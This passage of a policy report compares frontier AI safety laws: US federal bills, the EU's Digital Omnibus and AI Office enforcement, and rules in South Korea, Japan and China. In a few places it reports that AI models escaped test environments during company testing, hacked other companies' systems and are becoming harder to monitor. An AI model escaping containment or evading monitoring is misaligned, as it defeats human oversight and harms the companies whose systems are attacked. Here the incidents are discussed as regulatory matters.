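Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's framework duty almost word for word, and its nine listed topics are close to California's ten. Its yearly compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois.

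All developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only those that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would also need frameworks and compliance audits. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed verifier.

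These tests would cover some companies that the state laws exempt. A start-up that had earned $60 million over three years but spent $2 billion on AI would need a framework under the federal bill, but not under any of the three state laws, because its yearly revenue is below $500 million. An established company that earned $600 million a year and had trained a frontier model would need a framework under the state laws, but not under the federal bill if it had spent only $800 million on AI. If the bill also displaced the state laws, that company would no longer need a framework.

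The federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas the states let each developer choose its own standard. The verifier would then judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this test could be quite permissive. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits and the risk before anyone had much experience with the model.

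A verifier could recommend corrective action, and the government could order another assessment to see whether the developer had carried it out. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and people who violated it willfully could go to prison.

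The secretary's power would go well beyond the three state laws, but it would still be an additive departure, because developers would keep their frameworks and use them to show that a model was safe. The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, so the administration couldn't use an export control for that purpose.

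The bill defines incidents more broadly than the states do. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would arguably have covered the Hugging Face hack that month.

In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The preemption section has no expiry date. The meaning of "new" is unclear. California might argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the three state laws.

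The ceiling applies more clearly to the parts of the template than to other designs. It would probably bar a state license that depended on an outside assessment. But a simple prohibition on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one New York abandoned, involves no disclosure, audit or report, so a court would have to decide whether the ceiling covers it. A state might therefore lose the power to set a shorter reporting deadline but still be able to pass the kind of strict rule that developers fought hardest.

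The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, singled out the revised bill's emergency power as a distinctive provision. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the bill's preemption and to its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

### The Senate talks and the November outline

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would make developers legally responsible for designing their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block certain releases, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by September 14 and still disagreed about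 who should run the safety tests.

Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for a strong federal floor that states could add to. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition also called for standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts narrow and conditional preemption in its own plan for a federal law, so not everyone in the coalition opposes preemption on principle.

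Congress had passed none of this by the midterm elections. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. On November 19, about two weeks after the elections, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, of Utah, wanted room for states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

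| Proposal | Shared with the state laws | Main addition | Power to stop a model | Stronger state rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Published framework, incident reports, audits | Licensed verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate | Court injunctions | Barred for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Published framework, incident reports, audits | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks | Emergency orders | Barred on transparency, audits and incident reports |
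| Senate draft (September report) | No published text | Duty to design against catastrophic risk | Government may block certain releases | Overridden |
| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Framework, incident reports, transparency | Outside checks, though not yet in detail | Emergency authority | Allowed |

### Why Congress kept the design

Renewed concern about risk best explains the timing. For 15 months after the revocation, the administration pushed for deregulation, even though the EU, California and New York had all adopted the template by the end of 2025. If departing from it had been costly, Washington would have had reason to act well before Mythos. The November sponsors also talk mainly about danger. Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cites recent incidents and warnings from experts.

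The White House had responded to the same model with testing and export controls, so concern about risk doesn't explain why Congress chose safety frameworks. Legislators also had other designs available. According to Biometric Update, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join a federal testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner would create an AI risk board and define frontier models by their performance on dangerous tasks instead of by compute (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

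If lawmakers had dropped designs like these because they would clash with state rules, that would be evidence of lock-in. Preemption makes this explanation unlikely for the FRONTIER Act, because a Congress that overrides the states can replace the template without making any developer follow two American regimes. The bill's sponsors proposed to override the states but still copied most of the states' design. They may have agreed with it, or wanted a tested text that both parties could accept. They may also have wanted to spare developers the expense of starting over, but that is mostly a switching cost, which would exist even if only one state had a frontier law.

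Congress can't preempt the EU's rules, so a developer that sells in the EU would still need a European framework if Congress adopted different ones. But the bill's sponsors have focused mainly on state laws. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a fifty-state patchwork.

The coordination benefit could matter more for the SAFE AI Act. State laws would remain in force beside it, so developers would have to prepare two sets of documents if the federal rule had a different design. This gives the Act's sponsors a practical reason to keep the template, though they may also approve of it. They evidently aren't aiming for an exact match, because their outline adds powers that the states don't have.

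The state laws were still there to copy because of state autonomy. The White House wanted many state AI rules gone, but it couldn't remove them by executive order, and Congress wouldn't remove them without agreeing on a replacement. These obstacles would have protected a state licensing law just as well as a law about safety frameworks.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect two days earlier. By the time sponsors could reintroduce their bills, developers will have spent more on complying with state laws, so a federal law that made them start again would cost them more.

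## The EU's simplification of the AI Act

In 2026 the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act but left the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. It made the change through the Digital Omnibus on AI, one of a series of laws meant to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. The reasons for treating the two parts differently are easier to examine than the reasons for the US retreat, which involved a president, Congress and the states, all with different aims. In Europe, the same institutions made both decisions while reconsidering a single statute.

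The Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on May 7, 2026, and Parliament adopted it on June 16. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have begun.

### What the Omnibus changed

The postponed duties concern high-risk AI systems, whose providers must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives providers another 12 to 16 months to comply.

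| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

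The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and moved most rules on AI in machinery into a separate law. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. They also kept a weaker version of companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which the Commission had proposed ending.

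The simplification made the AI Office the only supervisor of most applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these applications, the Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order access to the system and impose daily penalties until the company complies. The Commission's powers over the underlying models come from the original Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that the delay to the high-risk rules doesn't directly affect those powers.

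The Omnibus postponed none of the duties in the frontier safety template, so it loosened the AI Act without departing from the template.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code of practice. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. If that reading is right, the code sets the standard even for companies that refuse to sign it.

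The Omnibus clarified that the code gives developers little legal protection. Legislators wrote in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. If a company instead follows one of Europe's official technical standards, regulators presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A developer could therefore follow the code in full and still be found to have failed to reduce a risk.

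The text, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal decision called an implementing act. The Commission now consults a board of member state representatives, then publishes an assessment of whether the code covers the Act's duties. It can accept a revised code in the same way, without a vote in Parliament.

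Keeping the signatories would be the harder part of a revision, because a company that disliked a stricter version could decline to sign it and prove its compliance another way. A looser version would be easier to introduce, but it would have to cover everything the Act requires.

The Act's four duties for the most capable models don't include writing a safety framework. Only the code requires one, so the EU could drop it without amending the Act. The European Commission has shown no sign of wanting to drop it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission's proposal, lists the code among the measures that make the rules clearer for companies. Since there are few procedural obstacles to dropping the framework, they can't explain why it has survived in Europe.

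### Why the duties on models stayed on schedule

According to the Commission, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Parliament and the Council gave the same reasons in the recitals, adding that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs too much. The standards were in fact late, though governments that want to deregulate may also prefer to blame late standards. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Orrick, also says that problems with standards were one reason for the extension.

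Model developers had a finished code, which most of the relevant companies had signed, and a single supervisor, the AI Office. A company selling hiring software, by contrast, would have had to comply in August 2026 without the standards it needed, and in some countries without a regulator to ask.

The documents explain less directly why the duties on models did not change. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no options it could usefully compare. It received 718 responses to its first consultations in 2025 and 513 to a later one. It reported broad support for simpler digital rules, but its summary doesn't attribute particular requests to companies or governments. The clearest government request about models came from France and Germany, which campaigned for a higher compute threshold. This would have exempted some developers and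 kept the same duties for the rest.

One likely reason the EU did not suspend the duties on models is that they already applied, as the Commission noted in its proposal. Developers had been writing frameworks and talking to the AI Office since August 2025. Suspending the duties would have had a switching cost, as distinct from a loss of coordination benefits, because it would have wasted some of that work and favored companies that had done the least.

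The number of companies affected probably mattered too. The duties on the most capable models fall on relatively few developers, while the high-risk rules reach businesses across the economy, many of them small. The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would save businesses and public bodies about €297 million to €433 million. Delaying the duties on models would have helped few European companies, and some small ones want those duties enforced. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, after the Hugging Face hack, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe's response had been "silence".

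The Commission originally chose to leave the duties on models alone in November 2025, five months before Anthropic restricted its Mythos model and eight months before the Hugging Face hack, so growing alarm about frontier models came too late to explain that choice. Alarm may have discouraged Parliament and the member states from adding a delay in the spring, since they reached their agreement a month after the Mythos announcement. They were willing to tighten the Act in a law meant to simplify it, and banned "nudification" apps in response to one new danger.

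The Commission didn't mention other countries' AI laws when it explained its reasons for the Omnibus, and neither did Parliament and the Council when they justified delaying some of the Act's duties. Still, the outcome resembles what lock-in would produce. The EU kept the duties that resemble California's SB 53, which was signed seven weeks before the Commission's proposal, and postponed the ones with less support abroad. In spring 2026 a court blocked Colorado's AI Act, one of the closest American counterparts to the high-risk rules.

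Coordination also gave the EU little reason to keep the duties on models, because suspending them would only have loosened its rules. Developers would have kept writing frameworks for California and skipped the European version. Replacing the frameworks with, for example, a European license would have been a better test of lock-in, but the Commission didn't propose that. A simpler explanation for the contrast is that the code was finished and the duties on models were already in force.

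### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has attacked the EU's digital rules as unfair to American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

The Omnibus gave providers of high-risk systems, many of them European, more time to comply, and gave the AI Office more power over American companies' chatbots. It didn't relax the duties on general-purpose models, which would have been the obvious concession to US pressure because most of the leading developers are American. This suggests that such pressure didn't shape the Omnibus. Trump's threat concerned a different law, though, so the Omnibus doesn't show how the EU would respond to a direct demand to change the AI Act.

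American pressure could still affect how strictly the Commission enforces the rules. The Commission could avoid a trade dispute without changing the Act by never fining anyone, but companies would then have less reason to obey. Shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. There is no direct evidence that the Commission has held back for fear of the US government, and a shortage of staff would produce the same caution.

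The EU also wants other governments to share its approach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Brussels had failed to persuade Trump and is now pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU evidently values common rules, but it went ahead with its own while the United States had no federal equivalent.

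### Enforcement since August 2026

On its AI Act help site, the European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and said that, in one important way, nothing would change on August 2. If these dialogues aren't enough, the AI Office can demand information, test the model itself, order the company to reduce risks, fine it or have the model withdrawn. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

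The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described them in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one.

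These questions cover much of what a safety framework should already contain, and the AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks. It may have asked because it found the frameworks too vague or wanted to check them against what companies do. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

Critics doubt that the office has enough people for the job. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on the few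 developers with the most capable models.

The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Its 2025 proposal estimated that the Omnibus's new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 filled by moving existing staff and the other 38 by new staff. If these are the same 38 posts, most of the new staff may end up supervising chatbots and other applications rather than the models they are built on.

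The AI Office's first big case came from the summer's hacks. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, whereas California required no report. When asked about the incidents on September 11, a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

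By mid-October the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies requests about the hacks, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month several groups, including Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about test results, because the strictest duties rely on what companies report about themselves.

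On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. The models escaped during the companies' own tests, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts have doubted that the Act covers this. The Commission said in 2025 that it would prioritize guidance on the exemption, with medical research as its main example. If a court sided with the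 companies, revising the code wouldn't close the gap, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act to exempt activities.

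## AI laws in Asia

South Korea cohosted the summit where companies first promised to publish safety frameworks, but its AI law doesn't require them to. Japan's AI law has no penalties. China requires companies to register many chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. None of the three has adopted the whole frontier safety template. If sharing the template were very valuable, these countries should have lost something by not adopting it.

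### South Korea's duty for the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, nine months before California enacted SB 53. Legislators had combined 20 bills into one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The act took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of it promotes the industry. Its table of contents lists 13 articles on developing AI technology and businesses and one, Article 32, on the safety duty for the largest models (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025).

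Article 32 applies only if a system meets three conditions, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article on the spread of frontier AI rules. The system must have been trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced AI technology, and be likely to have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The company then has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

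Article 32 requires the risk assessment and mitigation in the template, but the company reports to the ministry, not to the public. The act does require operators of "high-impact" AI, a category based on use in fields such as health care and hiring, to post the main contents of their risk management plans online, excluding trade secrets. As a result, a hospital software company might have to publish more about its safety measures than the developer of a frontier model.

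South Korea's compute threshold came from abroad. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2025, cites the American figure of 10²⁶ as one reason for the ministry's choice and lists the Californian and European thresholds beside South Korea's. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* shows that the figure was already in the draft the ministry released on September 8. By then, President Trump had revoked the order that introduced the figure and California's SB 53 was still unsigned, so South Korea was copying a threshold that no American frontier law in force used. The ministry may have expected California to adopt it, but it also wanted only "minimum necessary" rules, and 10²⁶ was more lenient than the European threshold.

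*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the act took effect, the government believed no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions. Kumar and Manning had counted two models above 10²⁶ the previous April, so the government must have relied on the other two conditions or on lower estimates of compute. Officials also described the safety duty as a world first, although the EU's duties and SB 53 already applied.

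South Korea differs from Europe on who is responsible for a modified model. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on a draft notice on how companies must comply with Article 32. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) objected that a company would take on the whole duty if its "substantial" changes brought a model under the article, and that the draft didn't define "substantial". Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a customer's fine-tuning adds 1.5 × 10²⁵, which takes the total past the 10²⁶ threshold. If the change is substantial and the system meets the other conditions, the customer must assess even the risks from the original training, which it never saw, and the original developer has no duties under the article. In Europe the original developer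 would already have duties, while the customer's fine-tuning, at a sixth of the original compute, would fall below the threshold for modifications.

### Fast reports and deferred fines

The draft notice would also give South Korea the shortest ordinary deadline for incident reports of any regime with part of the template. A company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It would then have seven days from that first report to describe its initial response and 15 days from the first report to explain the outcome. The last report would have to cover the cause, the damage, the removal of any remaining danger and a plan to prevent a recurrence. The September 2025 draft allowed seven days after a serious incident. Whether the ministry has since finalized the notice is unconfirmed.

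If one of the hacked warehouses in the earlier example had been in Busan and the model came under Article 32, the first Korean report could have been due at 9 a.m. on March 23 or on April 2. As BSA complained, the draft doesn't make clear whether the deadline runs from the first suspicion, a reasonable belief or confirmation. The March date is a day after the developer received the logs and two days before its reports to New York and Illinois. The final report would have been due 15 days after the first, much sooner than under the EU code.

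BSA also objected to the definition of an incident as a "risk" to life, safety or basic rights that has become real. Companies might assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. The Korean constitution protects many basic rights, including property, privacy and free expression, so the definition could also cover minor errors. BSA asked instead for a list of severe harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. Such a list would bring South Korea's definition closer to California's, but it might have excluded the Hugging Face hack, as California's did.

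For now, a company that misses these deadlines risks little. The act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,300), one-fiftieth of California's maximum, and Jie reports that officials impose them only on companies that ignore an order to correct a problem. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, officials will generally not investigate or fine anyone during that period except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

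In December 2025, the industry group BSA asked for more than that, urging the ministry in its *Recommendations on Updated Draft Enforcement Decree to the AI Basic Act* (2025) to suspend companies' obligations altogether. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry refused two days later but promised flexible enforcement. In practice, the result may differ little from a suspension. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

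South Korea is best classed as a partial adopter of the shared rules. It requires risk assessment and mitigation and is adding incident reporting, but it does not require publication and has postponed most enforcement.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalty for refusing. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. The act sets no compute threshold to separate frontier models from other AI, and it doesn't require developers to write a safety framework or report incidents by a deadline.

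Japan addresses frontier models in voluntary guidance instead. Its communications and economy ministries revised their guidelines for AI businesses in March 2026. The contents page of those guidelines, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), lists a section that applies the Hiroshima Process principles to companies working with advanced AI. The G7 began that process under Japan's presidency. Japan later adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

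Japan's law is designed differently from the template but barely conflicts with it. A developer that has written a framework for California can reuse it to answer the G7 questionnaire, and Japan doesn't require a second document in another format. Since the mismatch doesn't burden companies, Japan had no reason to adopt the template to spare them work. Japan may be giving up some safety, but that would be true whatever other governments did.

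### China's filing system

China's binding rules depend on the service a company offers, not the size of its model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company may therefore have to file for a small public chatbot but not for a far more powerful model that it uses only for its own research.

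The assessment largely tests content. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, including politically forbidden content, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. The company samples the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list it should answer.

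The authorities publish lists of services that have completed the filing, but not the assessments behind the filings. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can order corrections, suspend a service or have a foreign service blocked. Of all the Asian rules, the filing system comes closest to an incompatible design. A Californian safety framework explains how a developer would keep its model from helping with a biological weapon, but this does little to show that a chatbot passes a Chinese content test.

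### The Chinese companies' pledge

Chinese developers have also made promises that resemble the template. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares them with the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to have testers attack their models to find severe dangers, disclose the models' capabilities and limits, and set up internal structures for security. Some of the wording is identical, and Scott Singer, who later helped lead the writing of the California report, concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly.

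The Chinese text omits risk thresholds, the central part of the Seoul promise. It has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and it includes a provision on open-source models, an area where Chinese companies are especially strong. Singer suggests that limits on development may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown.

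These 2024 commitments adopt the template only partially and voluntarily, but they may matter more than their voluntary status suggests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. The alliance's recommendations and pledge from 2019 and 2020 later became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments could lead to law in the same way, but the government would have to decide to act on them.

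Two later documents come closer to setting the missing thresholds. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, lists risks including weapons misuse and loss of human control, and recommends countermeasures that aren't binding on developers. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It resembles Western developers' safety frameworks, but the filing rules don't require developers to have one.

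### India, Singapore and Vietnam

India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 and decided against a separate AI law for the time being. The guidelines are voluntary, but companies remain subject to existing laws, such as those on data protection. The guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents but set no compute threshold or penalties of their own. India's approach, like Japan's, adds hardly any paperwork for a frontier developer.

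Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, from May 2024, is also voluntary. It recommends safety disclosures, third-party testing and incident reporting, so a company that followed it would do much of what the template requires. But the framework applies to generative AI generally, with no special category for the most capable models. It carries no fines and does not include the template's central duty.

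Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, which took effect on March 1, 2026. The law sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. It mostly copies the EU's rules for uses such as hiring software and medical devices, which the EU has since postponed, rather than its rules for frontier models. Companies must report serious incidents and can face administrative penalties.

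| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | What the public sees | Incident reports | Sanction | Relation to the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | 10²⁶ operations and two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks; file results | Nothing required | Within 24 hours, in the August 2026 draft | Up to 30 million won after an ignored order | Partial adoption |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Developing or using AI | Cooperate with government policy | Nothing required | No deadline | None | Different design |
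| China, generative AI measures | Public service that could sway opinion | Security assessment and filing | List of filed services | Illegal content | Correction orders, suspension, blocking | Different design |
| China, company commitments | Signature | Test models and disclose their limits | Capabilities and limits | No duty | None | Partial, voluntary adoption |

### What a different design has cost

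In South Korea, the visible costs so far are lobbying and administration. Foreign companies must appoint a local representative if they had at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in revenue the previous year, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in the country. These companies include OpenAI and Google, according to the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The representative submits the company's safety results, so the ministry has someone in the country to hold responsible. An office and some legal advice are minor expenses for a company of that size.

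Most objections to the Korean rules concern their content. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, wanted a clearer separation between the duties of developers and those of businesses that use their models. A year later, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee was still criticizing the uncertainty over who owes which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the compute threshold blunt and said the reporting focused on process over performance. Both criticisms would apply even if every other country had the same rules.

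BSA raised the mismatch and asked the ministry to lengthen its first deadline to fit the EU's and California's rules. But it also wanted no fixed deadline for the final report, which neither of those regimes' rules would justify. BSA didn't warn that any member would withhold a model. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud division argued more broadly that differing national rules discourage investment in AI, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. The division still praised South Korea for spending the first year on guidance instead of punishment, and presented the country as an example for others.

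Korean companies don't seem to expect much trouble from operating under two systems. When the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* that people in and around the industry expected limited additional effect in Korea because the Korean act already applied. The September 2025 drafts had linked the Korean duties to the EU's AI Act and to a risk framework from the US standards agency, which should help companies reuse their compliance work. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has also translated and explained the European code in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서* (최, 송 and colleagues).

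In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over possible privacy violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese safety commitments two months earlier, and South Korea's AI Basic Act wasn't yet in force. No difference between frontier safety rules is known to have limited a model's availability in South Korea as much as this privacy dispute did.

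The losses from China's design are harder to measure. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and Chinese users have had to rely mainly on domestic models. But American companies had reasons to stay away apart from the filing rules, including political censorship, tension between the two governments and the fear that rivals would copy their models. The Chinese government may also see the absence of foreign chatbots as a benefit, because domestic companies gain customers and the state keeps control of the models' output. In terms of the five-jurisdiction example, China valued its own rule so highly that the loss of coordination hardly mattered.

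### Staying out and leaving

South Korea never joined the template, so it has no frameworks to discard or staff to retrain. Its case therefore shows how much joining is worth rather than how hard it is to leave. When the National Assembly passed the Korean act, no American state had a frontier law and the EU had no finished code, so there was little to match. By August 2026, South Korea's ministry could compare its plans with three American statutes and a European code in force. It still proposed a shorter ordinary deadline than any of them, and had moved further from them since its first draft. A government that put a high value on matching would have moved closer.

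A jurisdiction can easily change a deadline alone, though, as New York had found. South Korean officials seem to pay more attention to other countries when deciding on enforcement. Jie reports that they may extend the grace period depending on how international standards and market conditions develop. If the EU and the American states fined companies regularly, South Korea could start doing so with less fear of driving investment away, but it might never start if they relaxed enforcement. Simmons and colleagues describe this kind of competition.

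China is the best evidence that an incompatible design can coexist with the template, though only for a country with a huge market and its own leading developers. Zhipu has signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones while operating under the filing rules, so one company can at least formally accept several designs. However, a company gives up little by signing a voluntary commitment, and if Vietnam or Singapore created its own license for frontier models, developers might launch there last.

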